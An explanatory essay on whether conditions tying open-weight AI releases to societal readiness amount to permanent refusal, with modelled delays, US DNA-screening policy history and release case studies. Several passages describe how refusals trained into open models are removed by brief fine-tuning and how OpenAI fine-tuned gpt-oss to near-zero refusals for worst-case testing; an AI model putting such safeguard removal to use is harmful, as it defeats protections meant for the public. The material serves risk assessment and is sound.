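# Readiness conditions and the indefinite deferral of open-weight AI releases

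## What does it mean to make open release wait until society is ready?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Some large developers publish their models this way, while others keep the weights private and sell access through an online service. As models have grown better at finding flaws in software and guiding laboratory work, some researchers think developers should withhold the weights of the most capable ones until society has defences against their misuse. Under such a rule, called a readiness condition, a developer may publish the weights only when outside defences, for example in cybersecurity or biosecurity, have reached a stated level. The dispute over these rules is largely about whether they postpone publication or, in practice, forbid it.

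### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are billions of them, and a trillion or more in the largest models. Developers produce them through a long and expensive training run, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then run the model. An open-weight model is usually not open source in the software sense, because developers withhold the training data and code. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable current open-weight models.

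A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that this lets the developer update the safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Access ranges from models that never leave the company to full publication of weights, data and code. Zhang draws the important line where outsiders can download the weights, because the developer then loses all of those controls.

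Anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass them on. A developer who regrets the release can close the download page, which may slow the spread, but cannot recall the copies. Safeguards are also easy to remove. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that users can simply switch off content filters that ship alongside the weights. Undoing refusals that the developer trained into the model takes slightly more work: a few dozen examples and some minutes of further training, known as fine-tuning. An attacker may not need to do even that. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points to thousands of models with their guardrails already removed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and to hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

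Filtering training data is a partial exception. The UK institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removed harmful material from a model's data before training and found that this could resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times better than defences added afterwards. It is harder to turn a model into an expert on something it never learned. The institute's researchers still say that no current method offers a hard guarantee.

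A developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. It is the simplest argument for waiting, since a developer who waits keeps both options. But waiting also has drawbacks. Outside researchers use open weights to check developers' claims and to study how models work, companies run them on their own machines with data they cannot send elsewhere, and security teams adapt them for defence. A year's delay permanently deprives all of them of a year's use.

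### Conditions on the model, on the safeguards and on the world

A condition on release can concern the model, the developer's safeguards or the outside world. People often argue about all three at once, but it helps to separate them.

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability in the model. Zhang describes the safety policies of the large companies as sets of if-then commitments, under which specified safeguards or limits on access follow if tests show that a model has passed such a level in some domain. A company might, for instance, test whether the model can help someone without training in biology to produce a known pathogen, perhaps by comparing how people perform with and without its help. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang reports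 that in the same month Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

A safeguard condition describes what the developer has done about the danger. For a closed model, that can mean filters and monitoring. Anyone who downloads open weights can try to remove the model's protections, so the useful test is what the model can do after someone has tried. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI ran this sort of test by fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already in circulation. That is a judgement of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available.

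A readiness condition makes release depend on the state of society rather than on the model or its developer. Suppose a model can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs water utilities. Under a capability threshold, the question is whether the model can really do this. Under a safeguard condition, it is whether the developer has removed the ability in a way that lasts, and under a readiness condition, whether the utilities have fixed the flaws. A readiness condition can therefore be met even if the model itself has not changed. Anthropic did something similar with a closed model in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos to a small group of companies. Fortune (2026) reported that it hoped to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, summarised the position as no broad release until the most important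 software was "in a much stronger state".

In biosecurity, companies that make DNA to order can screen each requested sequence against those of known dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders. A readiness condition might delay the open release of a model that can coach a novice through making a virus until all such companies screen their orders. A much stricter condition would wait for vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment. The choice of condition greatly affects how long the wait lasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried in July 2026 that capable models might soon let people weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly, whereas defence against them would take several years in the best case.

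The readiness condition also differs from the other two because a developer can't satisfy it alone. A developer can retrain a model or build better safeguards, but it can't patch a utility's control system or make a DNA supplier check its orders. Its permission to publish depends on others finishing and paying for such work, and they may have no interest in whether the model is ever released.

Real proposals tend to mix the kinds. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They judge an open-weight release by where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what ability it gives misusers, and how resilient society is. Stronger defences increase the margin of safety and so count in favour of release, but the overall judgement doesn't depend on reaching a set level of defence. This is more flexible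 than a strict readiness condition but harder for outsiders to check.

### How preparing society became a test for release

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea of preparing society precise. It traces harm along a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm results, and wider damage follows. Interventions on development and diffusion, such as withholding weights, modify capabilities. Interventions further down the chain are adaptation. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and restrict who can open sensitive files (defence), and keep false documents on its servers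 so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

They argue for adaptation largely because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance is falling. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the trend continues, a government that wants to keep a given capability scarce will have to police smaller and smaller actors, perhaps one day individuals.

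Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. Adaptation in this sense cannot be a condition for release, because release is one of the things held fixed. They do argue that better adaptation lets society enjoy open models at lower risk, and that developers should release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time. But they don't propose that release wait until adaptation is complete. Their account also gives some reason to doubt that adaptation ever could be complete, because they define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place, and measuring the results.

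Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers the car as a precedent. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped bring down road deaths from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. This is encouraging evidence that societies adapt, but the adaptation came decades after the cars and after a great many deaths. Advocates of a readiness condition want to avoid that sequence with AI.

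In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts their premise that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier. She objects that although the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Performance that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be matched on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Rules for frontier models can therefore focus on a few very large projects, but a rule aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year and becomes more intrusive as it becomes less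 effective.

So she proposes to treat the gap between the first appearance of a capability at the frontier and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Her suggestions include training infrastructure operators, building the best models' abilities into defensive software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She would lengthen the buffer with earlier forecasts of dangerous capabilities and with limited delays to their spread, and she finds a delay of a year or two to open releases not far from her own view. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, reaches a similar point from the other side: in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he calls the lag of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing". (For cyber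 capabilities, the UK institute's estimate in July 2026, which Hedlin cites, was shorter, at four to seven months.)

Toner's buffer and a readiness condition both involve delay, but they differ in what determines its length. In Toner's account, the capability spreads on its own schedule, which gives defenders a deadline. Under a readiness condition, release waits until defenders are prepared. Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks in January, and open models can be expected to match it a year later. On Toner's view, the hospitals have until the following January to prepare. Under a readiness condition, the weights stay private until the hospitals are ready, however long that takes.

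The two arrangements also fail differently when the defenders are late. With a buffer, the capability arrives anyway and people get hurt. Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very fast, or the necessary changes prove very hard, the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not the danger of losing control of AI systems themselves. With a readiness condition, nobody outside the developer's chosen circle gets the weights until the defenders are ready, however long that takes. Which failure is worse depends a good deal on whether anyone can hold the capability back. If it will spread regardless, the readiness condition does little good and may lead the hospitals to think they have time.

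*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closer to a readiness condition. It proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. For frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, developers would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with their data, or would let people work with the model in a closed test environment without handling its weights. If there is no safe way to release a model, the developer should not release it.

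This scheme takes the state of society into account somewhat indirectly. In *Beyond the Binary*, preparedness runs alongside the tiers and includes incident-response teams, tighter controls on laboratory equipment and better public understanding. Özcan and colleagues insist that it must reinforce the governance of models, not replace it. In their article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they go further and ask whether a model can be released safely "under current conditions". On a natural reading, the same model could then fail while few suppliers screen DNA orders and pass once they all do. The researchers want concrete, testable criteria, though they leave much of the threshold-setting to government AI safety institutes. They acknowledge that models might become too capable to release safely under any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to some of them, and they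 think this may prove the safest course.

### Who could impose the condition

A company can currently adopt or drop a readiness condition on its own authority. Özcan and colleagues complain that there is no shared standard for checking such decisions.

A government could make readiness a condition of a licence that developers would need before publishing the weights of models above some capability level. Zhang notes that British and American agencies have recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, yet have no clear mechanism for doing so. Governments could also use export controls, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once developers have lost control of the weights, these work only at the right chokepoints. Governments can also set requirements that don't depend on society's readiness.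 Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Because the testing requirement applies to the model itself, a developer could in principle meet it without waiting for anyone else.

The third possibility is an industry norm, and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI may be an early example. A norm binds only the companies that accept it. Unlike companies and industry bodies, a government can help bring about the readiness it demands by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and paying for better security at utilities.

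Someone has to decide when society has met a readiness condition. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to withhold weights, proposes that before claiming a restriction buys time, a reviewer should state what protection can be deployed and on what schedule. Critics fear that without such a schedule, the wait could go on forever. Defences against a technology that keeps improving are never complete, and the people who judge them can raise the standard whenever someone reaches it. If they kept doing so, even in good faith and with a new and sensible reason each time, the weights would never be released.

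## How can a temporary condition become a permanent refusal?

A readiness condition ends a wait only when defences reach the required level and someone declares that they have. The wait can therefore become endless if defences never reach that level, or if they reach it and nobody says so. Defences may keep falling short because the required level rises, the list of conditions is long, or progress depends on other people's work. People may fail to declare success because the condition is vague, because they would be blamed more for declaring it too early than for waiting too long, or because there is no default answer when nobody decides.

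### A bar that rises with the models

Suppose someone could measure readiness on a scale where 0 means no defence and 100 means full protection against today's most capable model. Scores can exceed 100 because later models may require better defences. Defences stand at 40 and improve by 3 points a month, and the developer must wait until they reach 70. All numbers here are illustrations, not estimates.

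If the bar is fixed, defenders who improve by 3 points a month close a 30-point gap in 10 months. If the bar rises by 2 points a month as the most capable models improve, defenders gain only 1 point a month on it and need 30 months, by which time the bar and the defences both stand at 130. If the bar rises by 4 points a month, the gap widens every month and never closes, even though defenders are working as fast as before.

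In general, the wait in months is the starting gap between readiness and the bar, divided by how much more readiness rises than the bar each month. If the bar rises at least as fast as readiness, the wait never ends.

| Monthly rise in the bar (illustration) | Months until defences reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 |
| 1 point | 15 |
| 2 points | 30 |
| 2.5 points | 60 |
| 2.9 points | 300 |
| 3 points or more | never |

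The lower rows are very sensitive to small errors. If the bar rises by 2.5 points a month, defences that improve by 3.5 points a month instead of 3 would catch it in 30 months, and defences that improve by 2.5 never would. Probably no one could measure either rate that precisely, so a reviewer could honestly believe that release is a few years away when it will never happen.

The result also depends on the scale having no top. If some level of defence, say 100, were enough against any model, a bar rising by 4 points a month would stop there after seven and a half months, and defenders would reach it in month 20. Whether such a level exists probably varies by field. Screening of DNA orders looks like a good candidate, since suppliers could reach the point where every one of them checks every order. But a check can stop working. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it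 affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some protein sequences that researchers had redesigned with AI got past suppliers' screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs were dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared, but they had to do that work just to maintain their existing level of protection.

The bar for release can rise with each new model while staying fixed for any given model. In their article on whether open-weight models can be safe, Özcan and colleagues expect more advanced systems to face stricter conditions before release. Suppose each model's bar is fixed on the day it appears, and the bar for new models rises by 4 points a month. Today's model is still released after 10 months. A model that appears a year from now faces a bar of 118 and is released 14 months after it appears, and for one that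 appears in two years the wait is 18 months. Released models fall further behind the newest ones, but every model is eventually released. A given model is held back indefinitely only if reviewers keep judging it by the standard for the newest one.

There is a case for raising the bar for releasing a model as it ages. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we have no plan for preventing loss of control in open* points out that people keep finding ways to get more out of weights that are already public. Meta released Llama-3-405B in July 2024, and the commenter argues that later techniques could have made it the most capable open reasoning model if DeepSeek had not published a better and cheaper one. A reviewer who looks only at what a model can do on release day will therefore underestimate it. But the same example shows why the marginal risk of an ageing model tends to fall, since an upgraded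 Llama added little once DeepSeek's model was public. An older model should usually become easier to release with time, and anyone who wants to keep raising the bar for it should give a specific reason.

Refusing to release a model may itself slow the improvement of defences, since defenders use open models too, as Tse and colleagues note. Daniel Commey models the problem formally in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for substitutes, and attackers may find one sooner because they can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. In his baseline, which he assumes and does not measure, attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. If withholding cut the improvement in defences from 3 points a month to 2, they would take 15 months to reach the fixed bar of 70 and would never reach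 the bar that rises by 2 points a month. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because it also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute. A developer can reduce the delay to defenders by giving selected ones early access, but these will rarely include volunteers who maintain obscure software.

### Many conditions at once

Even with fixed bars, a reviewer may ask for several things at once. If five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of being complete within a year, again an illustrative figure, the chance that all five are complete by then is 17% (0.7⁵). If each unfinished condition has the same 70% chance in every later year, the chance that all five are complete rises to 62% after two years, 87% after three and 96% after four. Counting in whole years, one such condition takes 1.4 years on average, and all five take about 2.4.

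A list of reasonable conditions makes an early release unlikely but does not block release forever. Commey notes that tasks done in parallel finish when the slowest one does, while the durations of tasks done in sequence add up. If the five conditions had to be met one after another, the average wait would be about seven years.

Correlation between the conditions also changes the figures. If one underfunded agency has to meet all five, they may succeed or fail together, so the chance of meeting them all would be closer to the chance of meeting one. A condition that nobody can meet is enough to block the release, even if the others are met.

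Monrad and two colleagues at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio have published a real list of this kind, though they offer it as a goal for DNA security by 2030 and not as a test for releasing AI models. According to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, four things must hold:

- More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or the machines for making it screen both orders and customers.
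- A malicious buyer cannot easily work out which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.
- In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences.

Only two of these four items include numbers. They also conflict slightly, since publishing evidence that 80% of suppliers screen could help a buyer find the other 20%. If a government adopted the list as a readiness condition, it would have to decide what counts as cheap and easy, and who may see the evidence.

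A list of conditions can also grow. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open models because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is sensible, and adding conditions need not prevent release. If officials added one condition every year, each with the same 70% annual chance of being met, the chance that the whole list is complete in any given year would still level off at about 61%. To hold a release back indefinitely, they would have to add conditions much faster or choose ones that defenders can't meet.

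### Work that belongs to someone else

These calculations assume that someone is trying to meet each condition. An American attempt to tighten DNA screening suggests what can happen when that work is the responsibility of a government with no obligation to the developer.

The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. Under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023, officials published a framework in April 2024 that made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May 2025, his own order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave the director of the White House science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026),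 the new order cancelled the earlier requirements and left future policy uncertain.

The deadline passed without a replacement. The order set no penalty for missing it, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. On 24 June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the science office to ask whether a new framework existed. Ossoff (2026) quoted a warning from researchers and executives at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. Meanwhile, the government's page on the old framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said an update would follow "once the new framework is available".

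The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank. The office had taken 18 months to do work that was due in 90 days. The new policy is stronger than the old one in several ways. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and researchers who buy from other suppliers can lose their funding. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, the institute's duties depend on available funding, and the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies.

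If a developer had promised in May 2025 to publish a model's weights once the United States had sorted out DNA screening, the wait would have depended on what "sorted out" meant. If it meant publishing the new framework, the developer would have expected to wait three months and would have waited 18. If it meant having the rules in full force, the wait would be about 29 months. If it meant that every supplier screens every order, there is still no date, because that needs an act of Congress. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress and binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year after that. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles.

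This was also a favourable case. Hopkins describes a rare agreement between the parties on national security grounds, as well as industry support for compulsory screening. A condition that needed thousands of small water utilities to replace old control systems would have no comparable backing. Still, the government did eventually finish what it set out to do. The example supports expecting a long delay of unpredictable length. That delay becomes permanent only if the people responsible give up or never start, and the developer has no way to make them continue.

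### Vague criteria

Even when defences are in place, people may disagree about whether they are good enough. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reviewed policy on open weights. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* quotes a public comment by Anthony Barrett, who proposed that developers first offer restricted access and publish weights only when "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management has been established". The restricted stage would last until no substantial harms had emerged over "a sufficient time period". The proposal is cautious and reasonable, but neither phrase specifies when the restricted stage ends. A reviewer could accept the developer's own tests one year, ask for independent tests the next, and then ask for a longer period without incidents, all without changing the rule's wording.

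Precise criteria are the obvious remedy, but they have problems of their own. The same order of May 2025 also called for a new policy on dangerous pathogen research, and told officials to define clearly which research it covers. Such federally funded work was to stop at least until they had completed the policy, which was due within 120 days. Officials appear to have released it in the summer of 2026, some eleven months late. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* describes a change from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to check but misses dangers that nobody thought to include, while a judgement about consequences can cover new dangers but can be inconsistent. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the new wording will cause confusion, according to the Society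 of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

A precise criterion can also be met and still look inadequate soon afterward. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the new DNA policy, includes the reactions of two American experts within a week of the policy's publication. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a plotter could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the policy covers only new DNA-making machines, not the many already in laboratories, and she called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Neither was talking about the release of AI models, and both objections seem fair. But a developer who had been waiting for this policy would have had new reasons to keep waiting almost as soon as it arrived.

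NTIA defends some flexibility because evaluation methods will improve and society's view of the most pressing risks will change. A rule that officials could never revise would also be bad. Vague criteria can speed up a release as well as delay it, since a reviewer who is keen to publish can decide early that confidence is "sufficient". Because such criteria leave the reviewer room to choose, the reviewer's incentives matter a great deal.

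### Uneven blame

Economists who study drug approval have long said that officials face more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. Approving a harmful drug leads to identifiable victims, hearings and headlines. Delaying a good one may also cause deaths, but patients and their families rarely learn that earlier approval would have saved them. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a deserved award to Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration for holding up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Few officials, if any, have become famous for approving a good drug six months early.

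The same incentive could apply to someone who decides whether to release weights. Suppose, again for illustration, that a release would bring benefits worth 10 units and carries a 4% chance of harm worth 100, an expected harm of 4. Society gains 6 units on average. But an official who takes all the blame for the harm and gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit weighs a gain of 1 against a loss of 4 and refuses. That official would agree only if the chance of harm fell below 1%, which is stricter than society needs, though defenders may eventually achieve it. An official who gets no credit refuses as long as any risk remains, and because no defence removes all risk, that refusal is permanent.

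Drug approval is also evidence that the imbalance can shift. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters because people were dying while they waited for treatment, and the agency moved to speed up access to experimental drugs. People are harder to ignore when they can say what they are losing. Researchers and companies that want open weights are fairly vocal, but it is hard for them to show what they would have done with a model they have never had.

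Not everyone who makes these decisions faces the same incentives. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that falls on it, so if it earns more by publishing, it will tend to publish too early. Whether established companies earn more by withholding is a separate question. For politicians who want new restrictions, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls urging action before any harm has occurred "thankless" work that uses up a lot of political capital. On that view, legislators are more likely to restrict open weights too late than to keep the restrictions for too long.

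These examples are consistent with each other if blame tends to fall on whoever changes the existing rules. A politician who proposes a new restriction has to justify it, but once a readiness condition is in force, the person who lifts it has to justify lifting it. The same timid official might therefore leave weights open if no restriction exists and closed if one does.

### When nobody answers

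Under a readiness condition, the weights stay private until someone acts to release them. The result is the same whether a reviewer has studied the evidence and refused, or is too busy, lacks funding or would prefer not to decide. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that anyone takes up the question. The average extra wait is then 20 months, and there is about a 5% chance that the question is still open after five years. If nobody has any reason to take it up, the weights stay private indefinitely, even if defenders finished preparing long ago.

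A developer that needs a government licence can at least apply, complain and attract attention. But when a company promises to publish a model once the world is ready, the company itself must both raise the question and decide it, and outsiders may not know that there is anything to decide.

Inaction does not always lead to refusal. One of the policies that Commey compares gives selected defenders a model first and then publishes it on a date fixed in advance. If no one revisits the decision, the weights are published under this policy but stay private under his controlled-access policy. Commey assumes throughout that the laboratory can commit to the policy and timing it announces, which critics of readiness conditions doubt.

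The missed deadline on DNA screening shows the danger of setting deadlines without deciding what happens if one is missed. While the science office was silent, suppliers had no updated framework to follow. If a model's release had depended on that framework, the delay would also have kept the weights private.

### Which of these can last forever

Any one of three things is enough to postpone a release forever: a bar that rises as fast as defences improve, a condition that depends on people who never finish, or a rule under which nobody has to decide. Blaming decision-makers for harms more than crediting them for benefits raises the bar, but it can block release permanently on its own only in the extreme case where they get no credit for benefits. A long list of achievable conditions only delays release, and vague criteria alone don't push in either direction.

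Together, the weaker mechanisms can turn a temporary condition into a permanent refusal, though none can do so alone. Suppose the bar in the earlier example still starts at 70, but the rule says only that defences must be "adequate". Defenders reach 70 after 10 months. The reviewer, who will take the blame for any disaster, then decides that "adequate" means 80. Defenders reach 80 a little over three months later, and the reviewer raises the bar to 90. Each revision may be well justified, but if the bar rises by 10 points whenever defenders reach it, it rises on average as fast as they improve. Working faster only brings the next revision forward.

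## Has any open-weight release been held back like this so far?

There is no clear case yet of a developer promising to publish a model's weights when society is ready and then repeatedly changing what counts as ready, which is what critics fear most. Five cases come close in some respect, and in four of them the wait ended within nine months. The fifth, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, is still unresolved, but xAI attached no safety condition to its release.

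| Model | Start of the wait | What was meant to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | OpenAI's judgement after studying misuse | OpenAI published it in November 2019 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | A first stage of hosted access | The weights leaked after 12 days |
| gpt-oss | July 2025 | More safety tests, with no date | OpenAI published it in August 2025 |
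| Grok 3 | August 2025 | A date about six months away | No sign of the weights by late 2026 |
| Fable 5 (a closed model) | June 2026 | Stronger government systems | Access returned after about 18 days |

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles, but declined to publish the full version. It released only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the company as saying that people might use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI also wanted machine learning researchers to discuss when they should hold back their own work. In May it said it would release the model in stages and published a version with 355 million parameters. One with 774 million followed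 in August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

The aim of GPT-2's staged release was close to that of a readiness condition. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. But it did not specify how prepared society had to be. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the gaps between stages as time to analyse risks and benefits as the released models got larger.

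Four outside groups did much of that analysis. Researchers at Cornell studied how readily people believed the model's writing, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could detect the model's text. In August, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

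Some findings were worrying. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The detection results were the most awkward. In August OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful in practice, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In November its best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was not enough to rely on the detector alone.

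OpenAI published the full model anyway, along with the detector. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse at that point. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little. Other developers had also released larger models since August. OpenAI said it went ahead partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

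If OpenAI had made 99.9% detection a condition of release, it would have had to keep the full GPT-2 model private in November 2019, and perhaps for many years, since it expected detection to get harder as models grew. Although reasonable-sounding at the time, the condition would have held back a model for which nine months of monitoring had found no strong evidence of harm. However, we can't tell from those nine months whether staging prevented misuse or GPT-2 was simply too weak to be much use to criminals, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

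Many machine learning researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had delayed GPT-2's release to attract publicity, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the delay. It also depended on others choosing not to publish their own replications. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others.

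In 2022, Stability AI gave people access to a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Developers have no standard length for such stages, and if a developer shares weights with selected people early, one of them may leak them before the developer decides to release them.

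### gpt-oss and the test behind its release

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model for almost six years. It planned to release gpt-oss in June 2025, then delayed it until later in the summer. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it again. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and added, "we are not yet sure how long it will take us" (Gizmodo, 2025).

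When Altman announced the delay, OpenAI gave a safety reason but published no criteria and set no date, which is the combination that critics of readiness conditions worry about. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days later, so a missing date is weak evidence that a delay will be permanent. Outsiders could not check the stated reason. Some suspected that OpenAI feared comparison with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the same day as the announcement. Others had heard of a technical fault, but OpenAI confirmed neither explanation.

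More is known about how OpenAI made its final decision. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that an attacker could make. The company assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had expert staff, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

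The researchers first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it noticeably less able. They then trained one version to do better on biology questions with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the best open-weight models of the time. They wanted to know whether the altered model could reach the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They also wanted to know whether its release would push the abilities of open models much beyond what people could already download.

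The extra training helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, the main open model in the comparison. The hacking version barely improved, and no model tested succeeded in simulated networks without hints. The marginal risk therefore looked small, though Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability available.

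This estimate could be too low, because the training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and a determined attacker might do better. It could also be too high. The team did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

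OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the testing organisation METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision rested on internal rules and "a moving target", with no outside oversight. The claim about oversight is a little too strong, since outside reviewers were involved, but they could only advise and OpenAI made the decision.

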